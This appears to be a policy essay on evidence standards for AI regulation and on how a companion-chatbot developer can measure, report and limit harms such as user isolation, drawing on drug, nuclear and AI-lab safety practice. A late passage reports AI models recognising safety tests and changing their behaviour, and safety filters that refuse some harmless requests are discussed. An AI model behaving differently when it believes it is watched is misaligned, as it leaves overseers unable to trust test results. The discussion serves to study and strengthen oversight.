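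Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on overriding state laws in the company's draft bill was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He added that the draft did not include everything Anthropic eventually wants in law, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The draft would have left state child-safety laws in place, so a state could still have acted on a chatbot that isolated children.

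### Should AI policy wait for evidence?

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged a veto partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand strong evidence before they act.

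Their main reason is that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Researchers study what is easy to measure, such as openly offensive statements, more than subtle or slow effects. Companies choose what to disclose, and they also have a legal reason not to write problems down. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help an opponent in court. If regulators act only on documented harm, a company that documents less is less likely to be regulated.

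Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which cover what a developer may do, from process rules, which cover how the developer works. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a ban. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents would produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures.

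The two groups therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. In a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy, 17 researchers asked for a "high evidentiary standard" when a policy is "highly committal". A duty to report incidents commits a government to very little. The two groups could agree on most of the 15 measures and still disagree about whether a government should be able to stop a release.

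Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation, and Hiscott (2025) does the same in *Smokescreen*. The comparison is a good reason to ask who pays for the research. It does not show that the evidence about a particular AI harm is stronger than critics think, since people can ask for more evidence honestly. Hiscott acknowledges that the parallel is limited because some AI company leaders draw attention to the risks of their own products.

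Oil companies and chemical makers have to examine stated hazards, or search for hazards in a stated way, and show that the remaining risk is low. With a good enough study, an AI developer could show that its chatbot isolates fewer than one user in 200. Critics of a heavy burden on developers argue that nobody can prove a negative. This is true of a claim such as "this chatbot causes no harm of any kind", because the list of possible harms has no end. A law that demanded such a proof would ban every product, but companies in the oil and chemical industries do not have to prove anything so broad. The objection is strongest against a law that does not specify the hazards and also sets a high standard.

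Delay can also harm people. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration have argued since the 1970s that its slow approval of beta-blockers, heart drugs that doctors in Europe were already using, caused thousands of deaths. If the chatbot comforts some lonely people who have nobody else to talk to, they go without that comfort during every month of delay. None of them will appear in an incident database, because nobody reports the absence of a product. An authority that counts only the harm from products on sale will therefore underestimate the harm its caution causes, for the same reason that a company underestimates a harm it does not measure.

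The history of drugs also provides the best argument for the other side. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. The company could start selling it unless the regulator objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, repeatedly sent it back as incomplete, at first because the safety data were thin and later because of reports of nerve damage. While the company was trying to satisfy her, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It affected about 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. Kelsey had not predicted the birth defects at first, but placing the burden of proof on the company gave other people time to find them.

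Heavy duties can favour large firms because the cost of a study depends little on how many customers a company has. A £500,000 study of isolation would cost half a penny per user for a company with 100 million users, and £50 per user for a company with 10,000. Casper and colleagues answer that much of what they propose is already promised by the leading developers. That is a fair reply for OpenAI or Google, but it does not help a new company with 12 employees. SB 53 addresses this by applying most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

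Process rules can also be more intrusive than Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Casper and colleagues describe the downside of requiring developers to register as some unnecessary paperwork, which is reasonable for registration. But monitoring for isolation would mean collecting information about the private lives of lonely people, some of whom would object.

### A burden that varies with the harm

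A compromise would make the developer's burden heavier when a harm would be severe or irreversible, and when measuring it would be easy. A regulator could ask for a study before release if

p × s × H > C

As before, p is the chance that the harm is real and s is the chance that the study would detect it. H is the harm people would suffer if nobody detected it before release, and C is the cost of the study, including the cost of waiting. Severity raises H. So does irreversibility, because withdrawing a product does not help people who cannot recover. If the harm is easy to measure, s is higher and C is lower.

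For Columbia, H was seven lives and C was a small disruption to the mission. Even though a rescue might have failed, a small chance of fatal damage would have justified taking the pictures.

The decision is less clear-cut for isolation. Suppose the chatbot would have a million users and, if it is harmful, would seriously isolate one in 100 of them before anyone noticed. Suppose also that p is 10 per cent and that a six-month study would detect the harm 80 per cent of the time. On average, the study would spare 800 people from serious isolation, but it would make a million people wait six months for the chatbot. It is worth doing if seriously isolating one person is worse than making 1,250 people wait. Many people would say it is, but the answer depends on how useful the chatbot is and whether isolated users would recover after giving it up. These judgements involve values as well as evidence,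 so a developer should not make them alone.

Courts already consider how easy something is to measure. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 American ruling against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. A radio could have warned the crew of a storm and cost little compared with the cargo that was lost, so it was no defence that tugs commonly went without one. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not excuse a missing test by pointing out that its competitors do not run it either.

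When a test is easy to run, a company's failure to run it can be evidence that its product is harmful. Suppose that 70 per cent of companies with a harmless product would run the test, but only 40 per cent of companies with a harmful one, because some of them suspect what they would find. A missing test is then twice as likely if the product is harmful, and it raises an estimated 10 per cent probability of harm to 18 per cent. This does not apply to a test so difficult that nobody would run it, or to a harm the company has never thought of. A regulator would also have to judge how easy a test is by what a competent company could measure, because otherwise a company could reduce what it has to prove by deleting its records.

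A more serious weakness of the formula is that it needs values for p and H, which nobody has for an unstudied harm. A developer that supplied its own values could make almost any study look unnecessary, much as the NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse made the inspection look less urgent.

REACH avoids much of this problem by using tonnage, which a company knows before any safety tests. Tonnage is a crude guide to danger, but it is hard to dispute and roughly indicates how many people might be exposed. AI laws use computing power in a similar way. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> have systemic risk. Casper and colleagues concede that computing power can be a poor proxy for risk, but defend such thresholds for process rules because a mistake only gives the company some extra work.

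Computing power is the wrong proxy for isolation. A companion app built on a small model could have ten million lonely users and still fall below both thresholds. According to Kierans and colleagues, the EU can also consider the number of users when deciding which models to regulate. The number of users and their hours of daily use would be a better trigger for a study of isolation, and most companies already record both.

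## What should a developer do about a harm it cannot yet measure?

No AI law discussed so far clearly requires the chatbot company to study isolation before it releases its product, so the manager will probably have to decide what to do without that evidence. In the meantime, the company can limit how many people it exposes and make sure it would notice the harm later.

### Reporting what nobody has tested

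The easiest step is to rewrite the summary. The line on medicines should read "assessed, none found", followed by the probability of detection and the rate of harm it applies to. The line on isolation should read "not assessed".

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading such results as biologists read a new paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports.

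How a developer reports a clean test result also matters. Yu and colleagues advise developers to call a benchmark score an "observed frequency" instead of a probability of harm, because the score describes only the test prompts. They estimate that two systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in real-world risk, depending on how often users make dangerous requests. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish harms by severity.

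A company that writes "not assessed" beside ten harms may look worse than a competitor that never mentions them. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that developers often test different things, so readers can't easily correct for this. If a regulator or trade body required every company to fill in the same list, leaving a line out would no longer be an advantage. The list would still need room for harms its authors had not thought of.

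### Checking the instruments

To report a detection probability, a company has to measure it on known cases, some of which outsiders can supply. Anthropic pays researchers who find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that searches for jailbreaks. The company compared the system's findings with outsiders' findings from April to September 2026. It wanted the system's to be at least as substantial as those of all the outsiders together, and reported in October that it had met this goal.

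Detection probability depends on the overlap between the system's findings and the outsiders', as it does when two teams list hazards separately, so matching the outsiders' total does not establish it. A system could find 30 jailbreaks, more than the outsiders' 20, without finding any of theirs.

### Limiting exposure and keeping records

In a staged release, a company gives a product to a small group first and expands only after checking what happened. Each stage has to last as long as the harm takes to develop. Two weeks might be long enough to detect flattery but would be far too short to detect isolation. The first users also need to resemble the later ones, but people who volunteer for new technology may have more friends than people who want a companion.

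AI developers already restrict some releases. Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos from the public because it could find security flaws, according to Mowshowitz (*Claude Mythos*). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safeguards could keep up.

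Records let a company look later for a harm it has not yet thought of. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could search for old intrusions only because they had kept transcripts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to keeping central logs of all its critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models.

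To detect isolation among users, the chatbot company needs records that connect one person's conversations over months and show which version of the model the person was using. Logs of development work will not reveal it. If the company deletes everything after 30 days, its records will never cover more than about a sixth of a change that takes six months. It also needs to ask people about their social lives before they start using the product, because their memories a year later will be unreliable.

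### Hearing about harm and deciding when to stop

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that automated monitoring, employees or users can flag an incident under the framework. Those groups leave out relatives and friends, who may notice a harm before the user does. A woman might notice, for example, that her brother has become isolated and stopped visiting since he got a companion chatbot. The chatbot company could open its reporting form to relatives and friends and, as aviation does, invite reports of near misses, such as a user almost cancelling a holiday to stay home with the chatbot. Staff can test the form by submitting invented reports and seeing whether anyone acts on them.

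Outside researchers can help if they get what they need. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns against treating access to a company as a result in itself. A researcher studying isolation could learn little from the model alone. They would also need volunteers, records from before those volunteers used the model, and permission to publish an unwelcome finding.

The company should also write down before release what would make it withdraw the product. Once it has revenue and attached users, almost any result will look like a reason to wait for more data. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, found that nine developers' policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities. For a harm nobody has measured, the company's rule also has to cover missing results. For example, the company could commit to accepting no new users if the isolation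 study is not finished by a set date, so that it can't keep growing by leaving the study unfinished.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had a rule for what to do when evidence was missing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

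*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why Anthropic could not judge Claude Opus 4 to be far enough below the capability threshold for stricter safeguards, as it had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 did clearly better on some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it "could not rule out the need" for the stricter safeguards. It applied them as a precaution while it continued testing, and said it might remove them if they proved unnecessary. It also wanted practice with the safeguards before a later model definitely needed them.

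The main safeguard was a set of filters that scanned conversations as they happened and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Slower monitors reviewed conversations afterwards. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions. Anthropic also tightened its security against theft of the model.

The first version of a safeguard can be a poor guide to how much computing it will eventually need and how many requests it will block. Anthropic expected the filters to need only "moderate" extra computing and to block some harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier research version added 23 per cent to computing and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic. The paper's newer system flags 0.05 per cent and uses about one-fortieth as much computing as the study's baseline. That baseline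 used about 50 per cent more than the previous generation of filters, so the newer system uses roughly one twenty-seventh as much as that generation.

Nine months after the decision, the evidence was still unclear. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. If Anthropic had waited for proof of danger before adding safeguards, it would probably not have added them by the time it wrote this.

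Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the company kept its existing safeguards but dropped an implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Some stronger measures became recommendations for the whole industry, because Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. The company also thought the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed the next threshold, because crossing it would have required very demanding measures. Any company that writes its own triggers for withdrawal will have the same incentive.

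Under version 3.4 of its policy, still current in December 2026, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It does not specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. This discretion lets them use new evidence, but also makes it easier for them to talk themselves into a release.

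Critics have objected to how often the commitments change. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out in 2025 that the company had promised to define its next level of safeguards before reaching the level it applied to Opus 4, but had not publicly done so. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the 2026 version broke promises people had relied on. Anthropic publishes every version with its effective date, so outsiders can at least see what it has changed.

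Developers have continued to act before they have proof. In December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this judgment on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

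These precautions cover only hazards that a company has chosen to take seriously. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because nobody understood the ability well enough. Uncertainty about weapons, by contrast, led to stricter safeguards. The difference may be reasonable, since a biological weapon could kill far more people and Anthropic had a filter ready. But isolation is more like persuasion, so a company that followed Anthropic's example could leave isolation out of its commitments too.

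### A worked example

Suppose the chatbot company has checked its companion product for five kinds of harm. The detection probabilities below are for a harm that occurs in one in 1,000 relevant conversations. The upper limits on the rates come from the rule of three, corrected for harmful answers that the graders miss.

| Harm | Instrument | Tests | Detection probability | What the company may claim | Interim measure |
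|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice about medicines | Scripted questions, with a grader that catches 86% of dangerous answers | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Assessed, none found. The rate is below about 1 in 2,800 for questions like these | Monitor real conversations |
| Poor response to a suicidal user | Simulated conversations, with a grader that catches 70% of poor responses | 200 | 13% | Assessed, none found. The rate could be as high as 2.1% | Add a separate filter that shows helpline details, and run more tests |
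| Encouraging a delusion | Simulated conversations, with a grader that catches 80% of cases | 1,000 | 55% | Assessed, 12 cases found. The rate is about 1.5% | Delay release, fix the model and retest it on new cases |
| Helping a user to threaten somebody | A public complaint form | None | Unknown | Not assessed. Nobody has complained | Block threatening messages, and check the form with invented complaints |
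| Isolation | None | None | 0 | Not assessed | Release only to a study group |

For isolation, the company could recruit volunteers, give half of them the chatbot at random and put the rest on a waiting list. It would ask everyone about their social lives at the start and after six months. Suppose 5 per cent of people withdraw from their friends in any six months, and the company wants to detect a rise to 6 per cent, or one extra person in 100. The number of people it needs in each group is

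n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.01²

The 1.96 is for the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 is for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. The study therefore needs about 8,150 people in each group. If the harm is real, about 80 of the study's users will become isolated because of the chatbot, compared with 10,000 in a release to a million people.

Before the study starts, the company could commit to a rule based on the difference between the groups and its 95 per cent confidence interval:

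- If the whole interval is below one percentage point, it may expand.
- If the whole interval is above zero, it withdraws the chatbot.
- In any other case, including an unfinished study, it accepts no new users until it has better evidence.

The company has about a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly expanding if the chatbot isolates one extra user in 100, and about an 84 per cent chance of being allowed to expand if the chatbot has no effect. A result that permits expansion would therefore lower a 10 per cent prior probability of this harm to about 0.3 per cent, which meets Kaur's standard of odds no higher than 1 to 100.

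Missing answers could undermine the study, because people who have withdrawn from their friends may also stop answering surveys. The company should decide in advance how to count people who drop out. It could first assume that all the dropouts in the chatbot group had become isolated, then check whether the conclusion still holds.

Meanwhile, the company could stop the chatbot from sending messages that urge people to come back after a day away. Nobody knows how much isolation this would prevent, but the company would lose little by trying.

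### Where the comparison with older industries weakens

Engineers know what to inspect because they know a good deal about how steel cracks and pumps wear out, but AI developers have no settled theory of why models fail. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. There may also be no agreed right answer to test against, so developers compare the model with people or older software whose safety nobody has certified.

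AI also lacks physical safety margins like the thick steel at Davis-Besse, which resisted damage that nobody was monitoring. The closest equivalent is probably a limit on use. If isolation grows with the hours people spend with a chatbot, a daily limit would reduce it even if nobody understands the cause. A limit might do nothing about other harms, such as those caused by one terrible answer in the first minute.

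An airliner has one main use, but people may use a companion chatbot as a therapist, a tutor or a financial adviser. The model can also change often. Lee and colleagues note that many companies build on a model that another company maintains and may update without telling them. The chatbot company could therefore have run its 10,000 medicine tests on a model that the supplier has since replaced. The chatbot company should negotiate for a fixed version or advance notice of changes, and rerun the tests after each change.

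Some AI models recognise tests and change their behaviour, which a pump under inspection does not do. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) states that OpenAI reported its newer models can often tell when it is testing them. Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for signs that they treat a situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found strong signs of this in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with about a third for three other recent models.

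These figures do not show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting the size or direction of the effect. In an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found hints of test recognition that seemed to affect its behaviour only modestly. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test recognition may be more common than the company believes.

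A clean test result could be much weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises even some tests. Suppose a test catches a harmful model 95 per cent of the time if the model does not recognise the test, but only 20 per cent of the time if it does. If the model recognises 43 per cent of such tests, they catch it about 63 per cent of the time overall. A clean result then lowers a 10 per cent prior probability that the model is harmful to 4 per cent, compared with 0.55 per cent if the model never recognised the tests. Repeating the test would help if recognition varied by chance from run to run, but not if the model always recognised that kind of test.

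If a model may recognise when it is being tested, developers can make tests more realistic and monitor real use. This is less of a problem for isolation than for deliberate misbehaviour, because a chatbot could isolate people just by being good company, and the study measures users' lives rather than the chatbot's answers.

Software has some advantages over aircraft and reactors. Companies can record almost everything a model does. They can also restart it from the middle of an old conversation and change one detail, as Anthropic did with its hacking transcripts, which investigators cannot do with a plane crash. And they can reverse an update quickly, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people in about a day.

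Fast withdrawal is useful only if somebody notices the harm quickly. A company could withdraw a chatbot within a day of discovering that it harms isolated users, but six months after the harm began. Withdrawal may also hurt people who have come to depend on the chatbot, so before releasing it the company should plan how to support them.

### Privacy, cost and false alarms

People tell companion chatbots things they have told nobody else. If the company keeps those conversations for years, a thief could steal them or a court could demand them. Some lonely people might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew staff could read what they wrote. Anthropic limits its monitoring of harmful conversations for privacy and data retention reasons. Anthropic says that by April 2026 it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

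The chatbot company can avoid much of this intrusion by studying only volunteers. For other users, it could keep daily totals of time spent and delete the text. But volunteers may be unrepresentative. If people at risk of isolation are half as likely as others to volunteer, a harm that affects 1 per cent of users will appear in only about 0.5 per cent of volunteers. A company may reasonably decide that closer monitoring would be too intrusive. It should then report whatever it cannot measure as "not assessed", because respecting users' privacy does not make the product less likely to isolate them.

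Cost is a stronger objection for a small company than for Anthropic, which reported that it had adopted its stricter safeguards at "reasonable costs". A company with 12 employees may be unable to run a study of 16,300 people. Several companies with similar products could share one, although each would have to show that the results apply to its own chatbot. A small company could also limit its number of users until it can afford a study. This would reduce its revenue, but it would also expose fewer people to a harm the company has not measured.

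False alarms are unavoidable when a harm is rare. Suppose a filter flags 0.05 per cent of 100 million weekly conversations, or 50,000. If 100 conversations are dangerous and the filter catches 90 of them, only about one flag in 560 is correct. Blocking all 50,000 might be justified to prevent a biological weapon, but it would be a bad way to treat people who mention feeling lonely.

The response to a flag should therefore depend on how certain and how severe the harm is. Cunningham and colleagues send all traffic through a filter that uses little compute and passes suspicious conversations to a more accurate filter instead of refusing them. If a monitor flags possible isolation, the company could ask the user an optional question about how they are getting on with friends. The question would do little harm if the flag was wrong, and the answers would help the company estimate how often its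 monitor is right.
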